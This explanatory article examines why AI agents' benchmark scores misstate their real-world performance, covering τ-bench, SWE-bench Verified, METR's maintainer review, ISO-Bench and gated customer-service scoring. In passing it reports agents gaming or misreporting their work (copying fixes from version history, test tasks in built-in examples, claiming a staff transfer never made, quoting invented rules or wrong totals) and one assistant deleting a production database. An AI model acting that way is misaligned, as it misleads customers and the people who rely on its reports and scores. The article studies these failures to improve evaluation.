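# When an AI agent's benchmark score does not match what it does in use

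## What an agent's benchmark score is taken to show

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools to take actions, such as editing files, querying a database or sending messages. Developers and buyers compare agents by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a procedure for marking the results, and the score is usually the share of tasks the agent completed. The operator, meaning the organisation that puts an agent to work and answers for what it does, tends to treat that score as a forecast, expecting an agent that completed 90% of the test tasks to complete roughly 90% of similar tasks at work. Sometimes the agent does much worse than that, and sometimes much better.

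### The parts of a benchmark

An agent benchmark consists of tasks, an environment in which the agent acts, a grader that marks each attempt as passed or failed, and a rule for turning the marks into a score. All four are easy to see in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer service.

Its retail half is set in a mock shop with a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, 15 tools for reading and changing the database, and a policy document. Under one rule in the policy, the agent may exchange an order only after delivery. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. In one of the 115 tasks, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If only the return or only the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to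 hear both amounts.

The grader for this task compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state, which the researchers worked out in advance (here, the water bottle returned and nothing else changed). It also searches the agent's messages for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The attempt passes if both checks succeed, regardless of how the rest of the conversation went.

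Other benchmarks run tests on the agent's code, compare its answer with a key, or give the work to a person or another model to grade against a list of criteria. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript (the full record of an attempt) from the outcome (the state of the environment at the end). For example, an agent may write "Your flight has been booked" in the transcript, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also points out that an evaluation always tests the model together with its scaffold, the software that feeds it inputs and executes its tool calls. An operator who runs the same model in a different scaffold is, strictly speaking, running a different agent from the one that was scored.

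### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The success rate is the share of attempts that the grader marks as passed. An agent that attempts each of the 115 retail tasks once and passes 69 has a success rate of 60%. Because the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another, evaluators often run each task several times. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, its success rate on that task is c/n, and the benchmark score is the average of these rates over all tasks.

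Repeated attempts allow two further measures, one that rises with the number of attempts and one that falls. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it for Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single attempt, and 77.5% when the researchers drew 100 attempts per problem and counted it as solved if any of them passed the tests. Matching the higher figure in use would require an oracle that already knows the tests and picks the best attempt. When the researchers instead used the model's own probabilities to choose one of the 100 attempts, the choice was correct for only 44.5% of the problems.

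Yao and colleagues introduced the second measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), for work such as customer service, where every customer expects a correct result. It is the probability that all k attempts at a task pass. For a task with c passes in n attempts, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The benchmark figure is again the average over tasks.

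Take a task that an agent passes 7 times out of 10, and let k be 3. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts. Exactly one of them consists of the three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 99%. Thirty-five of them consist of passes only, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 29%. The success rate is 70%. All three figures describe the same ten attempts. (It is tempting to skip the counting and raise the observed 70% or 30% to the third power. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives a biased estimate of pass@k.)

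If the true success rate on a task is known and the attempts are independent, the probability of passing k times in a row is that rate raised to the power k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that passes 75% of the time passes three times in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. Which measure to use depends on the work. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is useful to someone who can test ten drafts and throw away nine, but not to an operator whose agent gets one chance with each customer.

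### From the score to a decision

An operator who decides to deploy an agent based on its benchmark score has to make three inferences. The first is that the score reflects a capability, such as settling customers' requests under a written policy. The second is that this capability makes the agent useful for the operator's own work. The third is that the useful agent is safe to deploy, meaning the operator can accept its errors. These inferences come from *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which draws the third directly from capability rather than from usefulness.

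A benchmark score is poor evidence of an agent's capability if the grader is faulty or the task is badly built, and both problems are common. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity (whether a pass means that the agent did the task), and seven had flaws in task validity (whether doing the task requires the capability being tested).

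These errors can make an agent's score too high or too low. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the input values but not the shape or memory layout of the data. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, the agent that Zhu and colleagues tested scored 28 points too low in the Chrome section, where 13 of the 46 problems no longer worked because websites had changed since the benchmark's release. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the key had "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less constrained scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic does not say how much of the gain came from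 the scaffold.

An agent can also pass a task through a shortcut that doesn't require the capability being tested. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) documents such shortcuts, and the inflated scores they produce, in an audit of 15 agent benchmarks.

Even when a benchmark is graded correctly, it can be unclear what capability the score measures. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe that people often claim "mathematical reasoning" for a system when the test measured accuracy at answering mathematics problems. There is some evidence that such labels are less informative than they seem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were separate abilities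 and the benchmarks measured them, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. The models in these tests answered once and took no actions, so the result applies to agents only by analogy. Still, it is safer to read a score of 60% on a set of retail tasks as the share of those tasks the agent passed than as a measure of how good it is at customer service.

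**From capability to usefulness.** This inference usually fails because the benchmark's tasks do not resemble the work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government catalogue of occupations, and checked a sample of the matches by hand. The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples they mapped and legal work for 0.3%, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers. Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmark builders, for convenience, favour work that they can specify in a few sentences and check automatically.

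An operator needs a benchmark with predictive validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. A benchmark that does not represent the labour market can still predict well for one employer, and one that covers the right occupation can predict badly, for example because its simulated customers are more patient than real ones. Keller and colleagues list how well tests before deployment predict behaviour afterwards among the field's open problems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. It recommends them partly because they suit organisations short of time, expertise or money.

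**From usefulness to safe deployment.** This step fails when the benchmark doesn't record the errors that matter to the operator. It may count every failure the same, whether the agent formatted a date wrongly or deleted a production database, as an assistant from the software company Replit did. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this objection to average success rates in general in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They had a language model check full transcripts from τ-bench for broken rules. Across the 15 models they tested, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. A success rate would not have shown these violations, or that the newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones.

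Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect. The same agent may be unacceptable when it acts alone.

### When the grader is wrong and when it measures the wrong thing

A grader error is a mark that contradicts the benchmark's own standard of success. The CORE-Bench grader was supposed to pass correct results, but it failed "96.12", which was correct. An evaluator who finds such an error can fix the grader and regrade the attempts to get a better measurement of the same thing.

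Debugging doesn't help when the grader works as designed but its standard omits something the operator needs. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a case of this in τ-bench, where the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it issues a return. An agent that issues the right return without asking still passes, because it leaves the database in the right state. The researchers say a pass may be "necessary but not sufficient" for success, and they accept the gap in exchange for a fast and objective check. Closing the gap requires somebody to decide that confirmation counts and add a check of the conversation, which changes what the benchmark measures.

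Anthropic's rule is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on a good task. This suggests a way to distinguish a grader's error from a flawed standard: have experts judge the transcript by the benchmark's written standard. The grader made an error if the experts would reverse the mark, but the standard is the problem if they agree with the mark and would still refuse the work.

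Some cases are hard to classify. τ-bench includes impossible requests, such as a change to a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change, and for these the correct final state is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks this way. They describe the flaw in one place as a failure of task validity and in another as a failure of outcome validity, and either seems defensible. In τ²-bench, the successor benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and booked a flight in a way that the grader did not allow for, so the grader marked it as a failure. Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer, which would make the fail a grader error, but the airline might prefer an agent that does not use loopholes.

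### Error profiles

An agent's *error profile* describes its mistakes more fully than its success rate does, by stating which kinds of error it makes, how often it makes each kind, and how serious each kind is. The operator's *tolerated error profile* states how often the operator is willing to accept each kind. Testing can measure the agent's error profile, but the operator has to decide the tolerated one because no test can determine it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) makes the same distinction between risk assessment, which determines what an organisation finds acceptable, and evaluation, which determines whether and how often the failures occur.

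Suppose a shop tries two agents on the same 1,000 refund requests, all of which its policy allows an agent to settle. Sometimes an agent hands a request over to a member of staff instead of deciding it. These handovers are all unnecessary.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 920 | 950 |
| Needless handover | 70 | 0 |
| Wrong refund | 10 | 50 |
| Success rate | 92% | 95% |

B is the better agent by success rate, but it issues five times as many wrong refunds as A. Staff can still correctly settle most of the requests A fails on, while all of B's failures are wrong refunds that have already been issued.

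Suppose the shop's tolerated error profile allows at most 20 wrong refunds and 100 needless handovers per 1,000 requests. A stays within both limits and B exceeds the first, so the shop should choose A despite its lower score. A shop with nobody free to take handovers might instead allow at most 100 wrong refunds and 20 needless handovers, and choose B. Each agent's success rate is the same for both shops because it doesn't reflect which errors they mind. Running each request several times would not help, since pass@k and pass^k are calculated from the same marks, which count needless handovers and wrong refunds alike as failures.

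## Code that passes the tests and is refused by maintainers

Developers of AI models have advertised their coding agents mainly by their scores on one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which grades an agent's code by running tests on it. In a real software project, the code must also be accepted by a maintainer, who decides what goes into the project. When researchers showed maintainers code that had passed the benchmark's tests, the maintainers refused more than half of it.

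### How a past bug fix becomes a task

An open-source project keeps its code in a public repository, usually on GitHub. People report bugs by opening "issues". To fix a bug, a contributor submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code (a patch), often with new tests. A maintainer reads the pull request, may ask for corrections, and merges it into the main version once it is good enough.

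The original SWE-bench benchmark draws its tasks from merged pull requests in 12 Python projects, using only those that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how each pull request becomes a task. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and it edits the code. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen, and the attempt passes only if every test passes. The first set, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, checks that the bug is gone. The second set, which passed both before and after the fix, checks that the agent has not broken anything else.

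In one task, the function kernS in the algebra library SymPy crashes when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The issue includes that example, and the hidden test checks that the function returns 2*x/(x-1) for the same text, so any correct fix will pass.

Many of the original tasks were less fair. In one from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue described a function that ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to give a warning with exact wording, which the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not read. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers reviewing each. It removed every task in which at least one of them saw a serious flaw, which eliminated 68.3% of those screened. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

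Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the screeners expected 91% of them to take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and that nearly half come from the web framework Django. They also point out that the grader runs only the test files the original pull request touched. An agent can therefore break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

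### METR's study with maintainers

A maintainer had to accept each of the 500 human fixes, whereas the agents' fixes only have to pass the tests. To find out how much difference this makes, the research organisation METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, asked maintainers to review agents' patches as if they were ordinary pull requests.

METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Together, the four covered 95 of the 500 issues and reviewed 296 patches from five models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5. A maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any refusal. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

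The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years before. METR told them only that some patches came from people. They may have guessed which ones, since AI-written code has recognisable patterns and a maintainer might remember an old patch. Maintainers also saw several solutions to the same issue, but METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient as they reviewed more patches.

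The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although someone had once considered all of them good enough to merge. Most of the refused patches were close to acceptable, and on average the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR treated the refusals as a measure of noise in maintainers' decisions and corrected for it by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate therefore gets a normalised rate of 50%. The test scores need no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

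After normalisation, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures are enough to work out the averages behind them. If the raw acceptance rate is m, then dividing by 0.68 raises it by 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, so

m/0.68 − m = 10.7, which gives m ≈ 23.

About 58% of the attempts passed the tests, but maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. Maintainers therefore refused about six in ten of the patches that had passed, or a little over four in ten after normalisation. METR summarises this as "roughly half".

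The normalised figure compares agents with people, on the assumption that maintainers are unduly strict with both to the same degree. The raw figure is more useful to an operator who wants to know how many patches will get through a first review by maintainers like these. The normalised gap is also less certain than it looks, because the 68% comes from only 47 patches and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. A rough 95% interval for the 68% runs from 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end, which is substantial in either case.

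METR sorted the maintainers' reasons for refusing patches into poor code quality (such as verbose code or code that ignores the project's conventions), damage to other code, and failure to fix the bug properly. The maintainers left a small number of refusals unexplained. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed without doing what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 did not get many more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet. It improved largely by turning patches that failed the tests into patches that passed them but were refused for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models.

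Some flaws in a patch matter more to an operator than others, even though any patch that passes the tests counts as a success in the test score. A patch with clumsy style takes some of a reviewer's time, or makes the code slightly harder to maintain if nobody reviews it. A patch that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place is worse, particularly for an operator who relies on tests to decide what to release.

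**Are acceptance rates rising more slowly than test scores?** METR also fitted a line through the five models' results by release date. The normalised acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. This result changes greatly with the choice of data, as the table shows (standard errors in brackets), so it is not solid evidence that benchmarks increasingly exaggerate progress.

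| Data | Average gap, in points | How much slower acceptance rose, in points per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, normalised | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, not normalised | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

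The gap appears in every row, but METR calls the difference in trend weak evidence, which seems right for a line through five points. The difference shrinks to well within its error when METR leaves out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on this benchmark when it was released, and it reverses in scikit-learn. A blog post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, disputes even the slight upward slope that METR drew through the acceptance rates.

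METR also expressed the gap as a difference in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by maintainers. The exact values are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified has few tasks longer than an hour, but the horizon based on maintainers' decisions was shorter for all five models.

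METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, because these no longer work on such old versions of the code. METR told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them to overlook missing new tests, which made things easier for the agents. All the runs used the same scaffold.

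### Results with newer models

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025. Models have since come close to a perfect score on the benchmark. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks on many models, lists Claude Opus 5 as passing 98% of the tasks that take people less than 15 minutes, 97% of those that take up to an hour and 90% of those that take one to four hours. That comes to about 97% overall. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models, so it is unclear how many of these patches a maintainer would accept. METR's *Notes*, its list of smaller studies, had no repeat as of mid-November 2026.

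FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, comes closest to testing whether maintainers would accept an agent's code. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and specified in advance what would stop them from merging a solution. Tests, automatic checks and a language model then apply these criteria. A patch scores zero if it violates any essential criterion; otherwise, its score depends on its remaining faults.

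One task asks for a new helper function that prints warnings, to be used everywhere the program currently prints them by other means. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The output is currently the same as if the helper had printed every line. But if somebody later changes where the helper sends its messages, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another, so the maintainer made this a reason to refuse the code. An ordinary test would probably not catch the problem, because the program still behaves correctly.

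Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results in June 2026, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the hardest 100 in a revised version of the benchmark, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. The revision makes the two scores hard to compare exactly. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that, among other changes, runs in which the agent looked up the solution on the internet now score zero. Still, METR's five older models are weak evidence that agents are not getting better at writing code that maintainers want.

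FrontierCode does not replace METR's study, though. No maintainer reads the individual patches, and the published scores do not show how many of the same patches would have passed on tests alone. Readers therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the gap METR measured has narrowed.

### Tests that fail good patches and tests that pass bad ones

METR's result makes test scores look too generous. OpenAI has published two audits in which the tests mostly look too harsh.

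OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. These roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, despite the earlier screening. Brand and Denain had put the share of invalid tasks at 5% to 10%. In one case, the hidden tests load a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails immediately. In another, the original pull request fixed three bugs, and the tests check for all three even though the task describes only one.

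This matters for METR's figures because METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. As a check, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that good patches fail more often than that in the harder part of the benchmark. If so, maintainers would have accepted somewhat more patches than METR assumed, and the true gap is somewhat smaller.

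The audit also raised a problem that can inflate scores. The issues and fixes have been public for years, and models have seen some of them in training. Given a line from a task description, GPT-5.2 could reproduce the human fix. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of them, the model recalled that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required but the issue did not explicitly ask for. Such memorization is probably partly why a model can score 97% on a benchmark in which so many tasks have unfair tests.

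OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks but takes them from past code changes in the same way. The recommendation lasted five months. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit those tasks too. It published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates to July 2026.

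An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI had reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher then judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

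Most of the flaws cause good patches to fail. Some tests require implementation details that the task does not specify. Some task descriptions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce, and a few are misleading, so an agent that does what the description asks is marked wrong. Only one type of flaw, tests that check too little of the requested feature, lets incomplete patches pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (roughly 69), compared with 4.1% (roughly 30) in the AI-assisted review.

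The true number could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. The filter worked partly from records of failed attempts, which are useful for finding tests that are too strict but poor for finding ones that are too weak.

Agents could also pass without writing a solution. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the original set-up let agents read the project's full version history. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark before OpenAI's audit because some models were copying the fix from that history.

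There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out, and even if they did, the wrong patches would get credit. Outsiders cannot recalculate the scores on the sound tasks because, as Ganhotra complains, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task.

Better tests would solve only part of the problem that METR found. They would catch a patch that leaves the bug in place, but not a working patch that is convoluted or ignores the project's conventions. Catching those patches requires a different standard, such as the one maintainers wrote for FrontierCode.

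### Faster code for the wrong reason

When a programming task is to make software faster, the grader can measure the speed directly. This measurement is harder to dispute than the results of hidden tests, but it does not show what made the software faster.

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) contains 54 tasks built from past improvements to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that companies use to run language models on their servers. Each task describes a part of the program that slows it down and gives the agent two hours to fix it. The grader then measures either how quickly the program begins its answer or how much text it produces per second. An attempt counts as a measured success if the result is at least as good as the human expert's, with a 5% margin for noise. A language model then compares the agent's patch with the human one and checks whether the agent worked on the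 right part of the code.

The researchers tested four agents, and adding up their results gives exactly 100 measured successes in 216 attempts. In 15 of the 100, the agent had not worked on the assigned bottleneck. Nangia and colleagues call these "lucky wins". They were unevenly spread:

| Agent and program | Measured successes | Of these, on the assigned bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, vLLM (39 tasks) | 22 | 18 |
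| Codex CLI, vLLM | 13 | 8 |
| TRAE with Claude Sonnet 4.5, vLLM | 13 | 11 |
| TRAE with GPT-5, vLLM | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Code, SGLang (15 tasks) | 7 | 4 |
| The other three agents, SGLang | 37 | 37 |

(Claude Code also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same model in two scaffolds thus did much better in one of them on vLLM and much better in the other on SGLang.)

Users may not care which lines the agent changed in a lucky win, as long as the program is faster and still gives correct answers. The researchers checked the accuracy of the output for every measured success. But an operator who assigns a particular bottleneck usually has a reason, and a lucky win leaves that bottleneck in place. Lucky wins also include patches with no relevant change at all. These can match the human's result only if the human's improvement was within the margin of error, in which case the task can't be used to distinguish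 a solution from doing nothing. A language model judged where each agent worked, so the figure of 15 is approximate.

Maintainers also merge performance fixes that don't make the program faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines performance fixes that coding agents submitted to real projects. Of the 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Many of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. FrontierCode checks for this by running the agent's new tests on the unrepaired code and requiring them to fail. METR's maintainers only read the patches, as reviewers often do, so they may have accepted some that do not work. In that case, even the figure of 23% is too high.

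### Whether developers work faster with AI

All these studies judge one patch at a time. Operators also want to know whether developers work faster with AI, and METR's answer has changed.

In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR now considers this slightly less surprising, given that maintainers refused code that passed the tests. In a February 2026 progress report, METR concludes that newer models do speed developers up, but it can no longer measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Many also now run several agents at once, so the time spent on any single task is a poor measure of how fast they work.

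## Customer-service agents that reach the right result in the wrong way

In customer service, the conversation is part of the agent's work, but the benchmark τ-bench mainly grades the final booking record. An agent can quote a false price or invent a rule and still change the booking correctly, and the record won't show the error. When three researchers also checked the conversations, they found violations in 27% to 78% of the passing attempts, depending on the model and the type of task.

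### Passing by doing nothing

The airline half of τ-bench has 50 tasks and, like the retail half, uses a simulated customer, a written policy and a database. Its policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket, lets customers add bags but not remove them, and allows compensation for a delay only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. The grader again compares the final database with the expected one and, in some tasks, searches the agent's messages for required text.

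Many airline customers ask for something the policy forbids, so the database should end up unchanged, and often the agent's reply doesn't have to contain any particular text. The do-nothing agent tested by Zhu and colleagues therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks. In retail, where few requests are impossible, it passes only 6%. Running each task several times doesn't lower its score, because it passes the same tasks every time. Its airline pass^k is 38% for every k. An agent that outputs all the data it can find does slightly better, with 40% in airline and 9.6% in retail, because a few tasks require only a trivial text such as "4".

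These tasks still test whether an agent makes a forbidden change. But an agent that does nothing passes, just like one that looks up the ticket and explains the rule. An agent also passes if it promises the customer the forbidden change but never makes it.

### Wrong answer keys

The grader also depends on the expected database being right. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and found many where the expected database was wrong. In one, a customer complains about a delayed flight but does not want to change or cancel it. The policy allows no compensation in that case, but the answer key includes a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails. A retail answer key requires exchanging an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. Other keys accept only one of several permitted results, such as a new booking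 with no checked bags but not the same booking with three free ones.

They estimate that such errors capped scores at about 70% in the airline half and 92% in the retail half. They also consider 31 of the 50 airline scripts and 53 of the 115 retail scripts too vague. For example, a script may tell the customer to pay with "the credit card" when the account has two and the grader accepts only one. Based on this audit, Rabanser and colleagues counted 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty and left them out of their own tests.

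The corrections changed which model came first. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 passed 45.3%, behind Qwen3-Thinking with 49.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 51.3%. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 led with 78.9%, followed by Claude with 72.1% and Qwen with 58.5%. Perhaps a model that follows the policy more closely fails more tasks when the answer key contradicts the policy, but the audit did not test this explanation.

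Scores also rise when evaluators drop faulty tasks instead of correcting them. Princeton HAL, a leaderboard run at Princeton University, lists a best accuracy of 58.8% on its *Benchmark* page for all 50 airline tasks and 83.1% on its page for the 26 remaining tasks. The change log of Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* records a different error, one that would inflate scores instead of lowering them. In December 2025 the maintainers removed the results of an agent whose built-in examples included tasks from the test.

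The benchmark has since improved. Its 2026 version, τ³-bench, includes more than 75 task fixes, according to Future AGI's company blog post *tau bench explained*. *J-tau* (October 2026), a Japanese version, repairs only 6 of 50 airline tasks and 12 of 114 retail tasks. Either the auditors disagree about what makes a task invalid, or they started from different versions.

Correct answer keys make the final database a better test of the result, but the rest of the conversation still hardly affects the score. Cuadron and colleagues measured this by comparing each attempt's actions with those of a correct solution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changes the database cut the odds of passing by 96%, while each extra or missing look-up cut them by 19%. They conclude that agents fail mainly at the steps that change something, which may be true, but a grader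 that compares databases would produce much the same pattern however badly the agent had informed the customer.

### Comparing what the agent saw, said and did

In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), Cao, Driouich and Thomas of the travel-technology company Amadeus propose a way to grade the conversation as well as the result. They divide an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and talking to the customer, then use four checks to compare these actions with the policy and with the data that the tools returned. All the breaches in the table come from airline conversations that passed the benchmark.

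| Check | What has to agree | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The policy and the agent's actions | Cancelling a booking for a reason that does not qualify |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and the agent's statements about it | Telling a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that does not exist |
| Execution consistency | The agent's claims about its actions and its tool calls | Never making the transfer to staff that the customer had agreed to |
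| Data faithfulness | The data from the tools and the agent's statements about them | Giving a total of $282 when the tools' figures came to $542 |

Each check yields 1 if the agent complied throughout the conversation and 0 if it slipped even once. Two more conditions concern the customer: whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes, and whether it answered every direct question or explained why it could not. The gated score multiplies the benchmark's own mark by all six:

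U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

Here U is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the other terms are the four checks in the order of the table, followed by the two conditions about the customer. If any term is zero, the product is zero. An attempt with U = 1 and U′ = 0 is a *corrupt success*, meaning that the agent reached the correct final state but broke a rule or misinformed the customer. Cao and colleagues also checked for a professional tone, the right customer account and the protection of personal data, but left these out of the gate because every model had a perfect score on them.

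(Taken literally, the four checks would not catch the do-nothing agent, since an agent that says and does nothing cannot contradict the policy or the data. Only the two conditions about the customer could.)

The researchers tested GPT-5, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral's Mistral-Large-3. Each model attempted every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 then judged whether each condition held, based on the policy, the task's answer key and the full transcript.

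| Model and tasks | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

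In retail, Mistral scores seven points higher than Kimi on the ordinary success rate but eleven points lower on the gated one. A shop that chose between them by the ordinary rate would get Mistral, which breaks a rule or misinforms the customer in three quarters of its successful conversations.

GPT-5's pass^4 in retail falls from 0.58 to 0.24. The drop is steep because a task now counts only if all six conditions hold in all four conversations, which gives the agent 24 chances to fail. Yet GPT-5 succeeded cleanly at least once on 87% of the retail tasks. On most of these tasks, then, it can follow the procedure but does not do so every time.

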